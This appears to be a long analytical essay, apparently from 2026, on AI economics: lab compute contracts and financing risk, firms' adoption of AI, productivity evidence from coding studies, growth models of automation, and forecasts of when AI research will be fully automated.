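The risk is mainly in the contracts for future capacity. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* describes a $63 billion deal in which three banks and the investment company Blackstone finance a new company that buys equipment from Broadcom and leases it to Anthropic. If Anthropic can't pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the outstanding amount, Broadcom covers the difference. For example, if Anthropic stopped paying with $40 billion outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would owe $14 billion and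 the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

The equipment might be hard to sell at such a time, because fewer companies can use the specialised TPUs that Broadcom produces for Google than can use Nvidia's chips. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, says such guarantees protect individual lenders but concentrate risk in the wider financial system.

Another agreement could make a fall in revenue more damaging by raising Anthropic's borrowing costs. Anthropic may pay up to $42 billion of its lease costs by giving Broadcom convertible notes at 9% interest. If Anthropic misses certain revenue targets, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can exchange the notes for shares at 15% below the market price.

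### If revenue stops growing

Slower revenue growth would take a while to affect Anthropic's research because the company has already ordered its chips for the next few years. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. That is almost six times its annualized compute spending in the first half of 2026.

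If Anthropic's revenue stayed at October's level of $81 billion a year, partner fees and marketing would take about 19 cents of each dollar, leaving $66 billion for a $103 billion compute bill. The shortfall would be $37 billion a year, before salaries and the smaller contracts. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and bank credit at the end of September and raised about $105 billion in November, so it could cover the shortfall for several years.

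It could also cancel the SpaceXAI deal with 90 days' notice from early 2027. This would save about $37 billion a year, nearly the whole shortfall, but remove more than a third of the planned spending. Most other contracts are much harder to leave. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus described about 80% of $518 billion in commitments as non-cancelable or payable regardless of use.

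Weak demand might even help research at first. Anthropic uses the same pool of chips for training, research and serving customers, so it could run experiments on any chips that customers didn't need. Research would suffer later, when the company had to decide whether to order the next generation of chips.

OpenAI has less room to absorb a revenue shortfall. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*, which relays a report based on unnamed sources. The plan for 2027 assumes revenue of $105 billion. If revenue stayed at $50 billion and costs didn't change, OpenAI would use up $95 billion that year. It says it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September, which would last less than a year and a half at that rate. Serving fewer customers would save some money,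 but OpenAI would probably also have to cut research or raise more money.

Raising money has already become harder. OpenAI first sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, then reduced this to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. On 4 December, after news that OpenAI's revenue had stalled, shares in Samsung and SK Hynix fell by more than 6%. If chipmakers postpone new factories because they expect less demand, chips will stay in short supply even if demand recovers.

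A slump would also make computing cheaper, at least for a while. Data-centre owners who had overbuilt would have to lower their prices, so an AI developer with plenty of cash could run more experiments for the same money.

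## How fast does AI spread through the rest of the economy?

The money for new chips must eventually come from firms that use AI, but a better model doesn't immediately raise those firms' output. For example, an insurer that wants an agent to settle claims for water damage has to work out which claims suit an agent, connect it to the policy records and write down rules that only the claims staff know. The insurer must also decide who checks the payouts and who answers to the regulator if the agent rejects valid claims. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but most of this work remains.

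### The argument that diffusion sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, base a general argument on such delays in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises the steps they describe: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people and firms start using the products, and organisations then adapt their processes and rules. Each step has its own speed limit, so faster invention doesn't by itself speed up the rest.

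In slides on the same thesis, Narayanan uses the electrification of factories as an example. Owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when factories gave each machine its own motor and were rearranged around the flow of work.

In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) apply the argument to programming, where AI has spread fastest. They divide the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can vouch for. They argue that AI has already taken over most of the building, so even instant and perfect coding would change little from here. In their view, the other two parts resist automation because someone has to judge what customers need and someone has to be accountable when the product fails, not because models are too weak.

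The main reply is that a capable agent can do some of the integration work itself, whereas an electric motor couldn't rearrange a factory. The agent could read the insurer's old claims, draft the missing rules, write the code that connects it to the records, and run alongside the claims staff for a month so that the insurer can compare their decisions. Each better model would also shorten the later steps. A new insurer could build its whole business around agents and have nothing to reorganise. *AI is Not Normal Technology* adds that AI's effects may be gradual at first even if AI is not a normal technology, so a slow start is compatible with both views.

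The disagreement is largely about how much of the delay comes from the work needed to adopt AI and how much comes from waiting for permission to use it. Agents can do more of the work as they improve, but they can't accept legal liability for a wrongly rejected claim.

### How many firms use AI

The most useful figures come from the US Census Bureau, which surveys businesses every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists the results. In the first half of November 2025, 17.3% of US firms with employees had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was 24.6% in early October 2026 and 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

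Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* why the Bureau's older figures on AI use aren't comparable with its newer ones. Until mid-November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", and since then it has asked about "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026, probably mostly because of the new question. It then rose to about 41% by October with the wording unchanged. The Bureau has since replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in the question to comply with an executive order. The share among all firms was 24.2% in the first survey with the new term, so the change seems to have made little difference.

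The share of American firms using AI rose at about 8 percentage points a year from November 2025 to October 2026. At that pace, half would use it by late 2029. If the share instead kept growing by the same percentage each year, it would reach half in mid-2028.

Firms have become better at predicting their own use of AI. According to TechInformed, in 2023 they expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later. The actual share over the following six months was 21% to 25%.

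Other sources give much higher figures. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, and reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and the data don't cover free tools. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) describes a Goldman Sachs survey of small businesses that had been through the bank's training programme. In that survey, 86% of businesses used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations.

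The Census data also show shallow use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of firms with AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often in sales and marketing. Firms with AI are larger than average. In the winter of 2025–26, they made up 18% of all firms but accounted for 32% of employment.

AI use is concentrated in large firms and in sectors that depend on specialist knowledge. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50% to 60% used AI that winter. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms with broader use tended to perform better, though this may be because successful firms have more money to spend on AI.

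Counting the firms that use AI can miss most of the growth in its use. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the share of American firms using AI rose by less than half in almost a year. Some of Anthropic's new revenue came from abroad or from customers of its rivals, but much of it must have come from firms that already used AI and began using it more.

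### From more code to more products

Heavier use doesn't have to mean more output. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed over 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work alone:

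| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the stages that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and human effort at the next. With that elasticity, the equal-weights formula used earlier for labour and compute implies that doubling the amount of code would raise output by 21%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Much larger gains would require AI to help with the later stages too, which newer agents have begun to do by preparing whole pull requests.

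Customers are another bottleneck. Since mid-2025, developers have published many more new apps in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, and somewhat more on Google Play. But total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not risen in any of the four marketplaces that one study examined, and a growing share of new apps attract almost no users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for internal use, which could account for much of the benefit.

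*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied such a benefit inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

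AI probably didn't cause the whole increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other methods gave increases of only 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. The developers don't seem to have simply gamed the target, since their pull requests became larger. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

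The results support Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adaptation. Announcing the goal changed little, and the gains built up over months as each developer used the tools. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. Many banks, insurers and government agencies depend on software written long before 2022. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

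Evidence that AI raises productivity across the whole economy is still thin. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds measurable gains in narrow tasks but calls the economy-wide evidence early and mixed. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the blogger aleximas at first saw no effect in the national statistics, but in March 2026 interpreted a large upward revision to them as a sign that AI was having an effect.

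### Who decides and who checks

The same company provides some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so within about a year the company handed much of the checking to AI, even though this work was supposed to resist automation. The share of pull requests with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, and the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

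The share of changes that the company later had to undo did not rise, which suggests that the lighter human review did no obvious harm. But that measure is coarse and would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet. People also approved many changes without commenting, so some of the remaining human review may have been a formality.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) measures who made the decisions in about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it, and Claude made the rest. The decisions about what to do were choices within a session, not broader ones such as which products a company should sell.

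Users' knowledge of the task mattered more than their profession. Novices had a verified success, such as code that passed its tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with at least intermediate knowledge. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. An insurer's claims staff could therefore build some of their own tools without waiting for programmers, but the insurer would still need people who understand claims.

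Claude Code users are also moving into the work that surrounds code. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% of sessions, while setting up and running software rose from 14% to 21%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that, among organisations using its coding agent Codex, the number of users who aren't developers has grown 189-fold since August 2025, though a multiple that large implies a small starting number. Within OpenAI, the growth was 12-fold. These trends fit the idea that agents will help with their own integration. However, Anthropic can't see whether anyone used what Claude produced, and Claude itself rated the Claude Code sessions.

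### The price of a finished task

AI developers usually charge by the token, but a firm cares about the cost of a result it can use. If staff check every attempt, spot every failure and try again until one succeeds, the average cost is

cost per finished task = (tokens × price per token + cost of checking) ÷ success rate

Suppose that a newer model charges a fifth as much per token but works ten times as long on each attempt:

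| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2 |
| Tokens per attempt | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Token cost per attempt | $2 | $4 |
| Checking per attempt | $30 | $30 |
| Success rate | 25% | 80% |
| Cost per finished task | $128 | $42.50 |

The newer model's tokens are 80% cheaper, but it uses ten times as many per attempt, so the token bill for each attempt doubles. A finished task still costs two-thirds less, almost entirely because there are fewer failed attempts to check. Free tokens would save only another $5 per task, so reliability and easier checking would now matter much more than a lower token price.

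At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Averaged over all pull requests, it rose from about $1.60 to $19 each. Part of the increase came from wider use of the tool, not from more expensive tasks. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, it accounted for about 14 of the 44 pull requests per developer in April, at about $61 each. That is probably cheap compared with an engineer's time, but it leaves out the time spent on review.

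The cost per task can rise because customers are giving agents bigger jobs. Anthropic estimates from freelance job postings that the work in an average Claude Code session was worth 27% more in April 2026 than in October 2025.

### What faster model improvement would change

If models improved faster, the cost of a finished task would probably fall faster too, and more uses would become worthwhile. In the example above, a firm that values the result at $100 would reject the older model and use the newer one. Agents that could handle longer tasks would also need less coordination. If an agent can do only one step of a ten-step process at a time, someone has to collect its work after each step and pass it on. An agent that can do all ten needs a check only at the end, although an early mistake may then go unnoticed for longer.

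Wider use could in turn improve the models. When an agent mishandles an unusual insurance claim, the developer can turn the failure into a training task if the insurer agrees to share the data. Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to depend on this kind of feedback from real use. Second Thoughts contrasts their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. AI research is a special case because the developers are their own customers and can learn from every failed experiment, so the software loop doesn't have to wait for data from other industries.

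Rapid improvement in AI could also delay adoption. Suppose a system costs $1 million to set up and saves $100,000 a month. If a better model will cut the set-up cost to $300,000 in six months, a firm that waits gives up $600,000 in savings but spends $700,000 less, so it should wait. If the set-up cost will fall only to $500,000, the firm should start now. A sudden acceleration in AI progress makes the first case more likely.

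Firms that adopt AI without waiting may have to keep rebuilding as the tools change. The company in He and colleagues' study used the coding tool Cursor in early 2025, introduced Claude Code that summer and dropped Cursor in February 2026. Its developers produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months of AI use and 2 times after nine. If a new tool makes people relearn part of what they know, frequent changes could reduce such gains.

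The Census series shows no sign of a general pause in adoption. AI use rose fairly steadily through 2026 while models improved quickly. But the series counts a firm that uses a chatbot for marketing the same as one that has rebuilt its claims department, and firms are more likely to postpone the expensive rebuild. If models improve fast enough, firms could therefore make only shallow use of AI for a while, then change rapidly once agents make rebuilding cheap.

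### Employment so far

Few firms say AI has led them to cut jobs. Bonney and colleagues put the share at 2%. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84% of business owners using AI reported no change in their workforce, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added some.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that large companies often blame AI for layoffs that have other causes. The payments company Block cited AI when it cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. They also cite a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were already using.

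AI's effect is more likely to appear in hiring. According to Federal Reserve economists cited by Narayanan and Kapoor, employment of American software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Stanford HAI sees signs that the youngest workers in jobs exposed to AI are the most affected.

The cause is harder to establish because technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply around the time ChatGPT came out, so hiring of junior programmers might have fallen anyway. Estimates of AI's effect depend on how well they account for this. Bonney and colleagues found that employment tended to fall at firms that had deployed AI in more business functions or invested more in it, while use by individual workers had no such link once the researchers accounted for deployment and investment. This fits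 the view that integrating AI more deeply reduces jobs, but firms that are already shrinking may have more reason to automate.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand for software engineers to stay steady or grow, because cheaper software will lead customers to buy much more of it. If AI reduces the labour needed for each product by a third, customers must buy 50% more products to keep employment unchanged. In the app marketplaces, supply has grown but total use has not, so there is little sign of that extra demand yet.

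## What would self-improving AI do to economic growth?

If every firm adopted today's AI, output would rise, but growth would fall back once adoption was complete. For growth to stay higher, new ideas and the machines that put them to use would have to keep arriving faster. Economists worked out the conditions under which AI could cause this well before AI could do any research.

### Why growth has been so steady

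Income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year for some 150 years. Economists usually attribute long-run growth to ideas, which differ from workers and machines because any number of factories can use the same design at once. A country that doubles its factories and workers doubles its output with the same designs, and if it also improves the designs, output more than doubles. Growth could therefore keep speeding up if extra output always led to extra inventors.

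*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) argues that a feedback loop sped up economic growth roughly until 1880. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. The growth of world output passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But by then people in rich countries were having fewer children as they got richer, so extra output no longer produced extra inventors. The oldest figures are very uncertain, and Davidson notes that most research describes a single step up in growth around the Industrial Revolution instead.

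In the growth equation used earlier for software, steady growth equals *r* times the growth rate of research effort. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an *r* of about 0.32 for the American economy. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 6% a year to raise productivity by 2% a year, which can't go on forever if the population hardly grows.

### What changes when machines do the research

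*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats research as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. If AI automates a fixed percentage of the remaining tasks each year, the same number of researchers can concentrate on fewer tasks each year. With an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5, automating 2% of the remaining tasks each year has the same effect as increasing the number of researchers by 4% a year. Growth is then higher but still steady. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* similarly describes gains in AI efficiency as population growth for AI labour.

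Once machines do all the research, a richer economy can simply buy more researchers, which restores the loop that Davidson thinks ended around 1880. Whether growth then explodes also depends on how much of ordinary production machines can do. Let *a* be the percentage by which output rises when the stock of machines, including AI, rises by 1%. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, growth keeps accelerating if

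*r* + *a* > 1

Capital earns about a third of income today, which suggests an *a* of about 0.33. Adding an *r* of 0.32 gives 0.65, which is below 1, so growth would not explode even if AI did all the research. It would explode if *a* rose above 0.68, meaning that machines did more than about two-thirds of the work of production. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1. If the elasticity is lower, the tasks left to people eventually hold growth back, and growth can explode only if machines take over all of those tasks.

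The estimates of *r* for AI software were mostly well above 0.32, so AI might speed up its own improvement without also speeding up economic growth.

AI could also change *r* itself. Aghion and colleagues point out that ideas may be getting harder to find partly because researchers have more and more to learn before they can contribute. An AI that can absorb far more knowledge than a person would ease that problem. But if ideas are harder to find because fewer good ones are left, a better researcher won't find many more.

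### The case for explosive growth

Economists usually define explosive growth as growth in world output of more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30%, output would double every 2.6 years. In Davidson's main example, a company starts selling robots that can do any job a person can, at lower cost. Firms use part of their output to buy robots, which produce more goods and ideas, and this lets firms buy still more robots.

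Erdil and Besiroglu show that AI could speed up growth even if technology stopped improving. They estimate that computing equivalent to one human worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If such AI could replace workers, the economy would grow by over 30% a year as long as people invested at least 20% of output, which is a normal rate for a rich country.

The $15,000 depends on a very uncertain estimate of how much calculation a human brain does. If the brain does ten times as much as estimated, the cost would be $150,000 per worker, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that computing gets cheaper. If its price halves every two and a half years, the $150,000 falls to about $9,000 in ten years. But these figures leave out the cost of robot bodies, and a rush to buy chips would push up their price, as it did in early 2026.

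The case therefore depends on AI that can do nearly all work, including physical work, on enough energy, land and materials to keep expanding, and on governments allowing the expansion. No large economy has come close to this pace. China averaged 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, mostly by catching up with technology that already existed elsewhere. Davidson answers that 3% growth would have looked just as impossible in 1400.

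In 2021 he put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, and a more than one-in-three chance that explosive growth would follow if it did. Erdil and Besiroglu gave explosive growth by 2100 about even odds. Both estimates are personal judgements made before there was evidence that AI can do research tasks.

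### What infinitely productive software would add

Charles Jones, who wrote the 1995 model behind the growth equation, is the best-known critic of these forecasts. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats the economy as a chain of essential tasks limited by its "weak links". For example, even perfect software can't replace the nurses a hospital needs.

Suppose that AI makes some tasks infinitely productive, that these tasks account for a share *s* of the value of output, and that nothing else changes. With an elasticity of substitution σ, output is multiplied by

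(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1−σ))

If σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the multiple is 1/(1 − *s*). Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For tasks worth 30% of output, the multiple is 1/0.7, a gain of 43%. Most of that gain would come from the first tenfold increase in the tasks' productivity, which would raise output by 37%.

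| Share of output automated | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| 30% | 1.17 times | 1.43 times | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The elasticity matters little when AI automates only software, but enormously when it automates nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labour in the American economy, though that isn't the same as how easily other tasks can make up for a missing one.

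The formula also assumes that people and equipment stay in their current tasks. If AI takes over programming, some programmers will retrain as nurses or electricians, which strengthens the weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu include this shift. In their example, AI automates 90% of tasks and σ is 0.5. Under Jones and Tonetti's formula, output would become 10 times as large. But if all the freed people and equipment move to the remaining 10% of tasks, each of those tasks gets 10 times the resources, and output becomes 100 times as large.

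The same shift would raise the 43% gain to 104%. That figure is too optimistic for the first few years, because a programmer can't quickly retrain as a surgeon and a data centre can't become a hospital. But over several decades, it is just as unrealistic to assume that nobody moves to different work.

A hundredfold gain would mean growth of 58% a year if it took ten years, but less than 10% a year if it took fifty. Whether growth is explosive therefore depends as much on the speed of automation as on its extent.

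### How fast the weak links disappear

Jones and Tonetti use history to estimate that speed. They calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would not have happened, even if machines had kept improving at the tasks already automated. Growth came mostly from moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines.

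Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. In a faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as those in the computer industry did. Growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Output becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If such tasks exist, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

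The results depend on weak data. No statistics record which tasks firms automated in which year, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate this, which they call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers may change.

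Still, these simulations show that the two camps agree on more than their forecasts suggest. Davidson accepts that a single essential task that can't be automated could prevent explosive growth, and growth explodes in Jones and Tonetti's own model once machines can do everything. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the dispute largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks, but much of it is about when automation will arrive. Replying to Jones in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

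Past automation is a poor guide to that date if AI takes over inventing and installing automation, because people did all of that work before. But there is no evidence yet that AI is speeding up the automation of construction or nursing, and Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates.

### Small estimates and missing signs

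Estimates for the next few years are much lower. According to Jones and Tonetti, the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his empirical choices and estimated 0.7 points a year.

Multiplying the share of work that AI affects by the average cost saving gives numbers like these. If AI saves 15% of the cost of tasks that make up 5% of output, productivity rises by 0.75% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. A saving of 25% on 28% of output gives 7%, or 0.7 points a year. The calculation assumes that AI makes existing work cheaper and leaves the pace of invention unchanged. It is reasonable for a tool that firms adopt gradually, but it can't be used to predict what happens if AI takes over research.

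The economist William Nordhaus looked for signs in economic data that growth was about to explode. Davidson reports that Nordhaus found none, and accepted in 2021 that this made explosive growth unlikely within about twenty years. But such signs may appear late. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, a future that ends in explosive growth and one that ends in near-stagnation look the same for the next 75 years. Statistics can also miss the early stages. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research showing that firms may first have to spend heavily on reorganisation and training, much of which isn't recorded as investment.

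Economists have not expected unusual growth. In a survey that Davidson describes, experts predicted on average that world output per person would grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and all were at least 90% sure it would stay below 5%. However, nobody asked them to consider advanced AI, and they did not specialise in long-run forecasting.

### A software boom without robots

A fast software loop could produce AI that outperforms every researcher and programmer while people still lay bricks and care for patients. Jones and Tonetti estimate that work someone could do remotely on a computer makes up about a third of output. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, making that work infinitely productive would raise output by 50%. If this took ten years, it would add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, which would then fall back. If everyone could move freely to the remaining work, output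 would rise by 125%, or a little over 8% a year over the same decade. Either would be an extraordinary boom for a rich country, but not explosive growth. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* reaches the same conclusion about automating all remote jobs, because most jobs also involve physical actions.

Aghion and colleagues note that the fastest computers became about 100 billion times faster between 1943 and 2016, yet economic growth did not accelerate. AI may have a larger effect, since those computers could do only a narrow kind of work, but it too could improve rapidly without accelerating growth.

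The boom could continue if AI invented much better robots, batteries and construction methods. Aghion and colleagues model this by letting machine intelligence raise the productivity of physical work. Output then explodes along with intelligence, unless natural laws set a limit. For example, no design can let a power station turn all its heat into electricity. Very rapid invention could also discourage human researchers, because a firm whose new products become obsolete almost at once earns too little from them to pay for the research that still needs people.

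*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by Davidson and three co-authors in which the feedback loop could continue despite some bottlenecks if automation advanced fast enough. But a loop that includes physical production would also require very fast construction. At 30% annual growth, the economy would have to roughly double its factories, power stations and mines every 2.6 years, while a single large data centre now takes two years or more to build. Erdil and Besiroglu find that investment delays of a few years would reduce growth only slightly in their model. For that to hold in practice, robots would probably have to shorten construction times as well as replace the builders.

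### Who would earn the gains

Automation doesn't necessarily make the owners of automated work rich. In the software boom, digital work becomes so plentiful that competition drives its price down. In Jones and Tonetti's formula, digital work's share of income falls to zero, and the whole gain goes to suppliers of what is still scarce, such as care workers, electricians or the owners of land and power stations. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, workers keep about two-thirds of all income even as the share of tasks they do falls toward zero.

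That average would include large losses for some workers. If translation became almost free, translators would have to find other jobs, and if millions of office workers trained as electricians, electricians' wages would rise less or even fall. Cheap digital work could also weaken the loop in which AI revenue pays for more chips. An AI developer would keep its profits only if it had few competitors or if a shortage of computing power kept prices up.

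Full automation would reverse the result for workers. If a machine could do any job for $20,000 a year, no employer would pay a person much more for the same work. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) concludes that physical capital, such as computers and robots, would become the bottleneck and its share of income would approach 100%. The shares of human work and AI software would approach zero, although the software's share might rise sharply for a while before hardware ran short. Income would depend on who owned the hardware, so a retired person with shares in chip factories could get much richer while a skilled worker without savings became poor.

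In Jones and Tonetti's data, capital's share of American business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. Most of that rise came before AI could do much office work, so it is weak evidence of a shift toward full automation. A stable share wouldn't rule out such a shift, because in their main simulation growth accelerates while the share stays near 36%.

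## How soon might AI research be fully automated?

Forecasts made in 2026 of when AI will be able to do all AI research, or reach a related milestone, range from early 2027 to about 2050. Much of the range exists because forecasters are predicting different events.

The earliest dates are from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May, in *Import AI 455* (2026), that AI systems were about to start building themselves. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports the odds he gave. In October he moved the date forward, in a statement quoted in NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself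 By 2027* (2026).

The table adds OpenAI's target and the September paper by Chan and colleagues. It also includes Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, and the expert panel from the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| Source | Event | Date or probability | Condition | Made in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | A company would rather have only AI researchers than only the best human ones | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 |
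| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Presumably the same | November 2026 |
| The Decoder, on Clark | AI trains a more powerful successor with no human involved | 30% by 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 | None stated | May 2026 |
| NDTV, on Clark | "Full" recursive self-improvement becomes possible | "More likely" in 2027, previously 2028 | None stated | October 2026 |
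| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | A target, not a forecast | Repeated in September 2026 |
| Chan and colleagues | AI can do research projects that take months | Mid-2028 | Tentative; trends continue | September 2026 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | None | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | October 2032 | None | July 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | It happens before 2100, which has an 80% chance | April–May 2026 |

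The AI Futures Project's first event compares AI working alone with people working alone. Suppose AI alone would get 100 units of research done, the best human researchers alone 80, and both together 130. The event would have happened, but the company would still get 30% more done by keeping its researchers. Clark's May forecast is about AI that needs no people at all, but that AI doesn't have to be better than the best researchers. A slow and wasteful system would count if it trained a slightly better successor by itself.

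Clark's October statement is also a smaller change than the headlines suggest. If "by 2027" in his May forecast meant by the end of that year, he gave the period up to then a 30% chance and 2028 no more than that. A shift of a few points could therefore make 2027 the likelier year, and the statement NDTV quotes contains no new percentage. One of his reasons was the *TasteVal* benchmark. Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) points out that the models tested on it did not have to choose the problem, train a new AI or decide how to change their own system.

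AI could automate its own field long before it outperformed the best lawyers and teachers, so the panel's date of 2050 is compatible with a forecast of 2028 for AI research. Neither Metaculus question is about AI research, and the harder one requires a system that can assemble a model car.

People often drop the qualifications from companies' statements when they repeat them. According to therandomarchivist, Anthropic called it plausible that AI could "fully automate or dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. *Monday AI Radar 23* (2026) turned this into a claim that Anthropic was on track to fully automate its research by then. Anthropic has since said that it has met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, so the original statement could prove correct without full automation.

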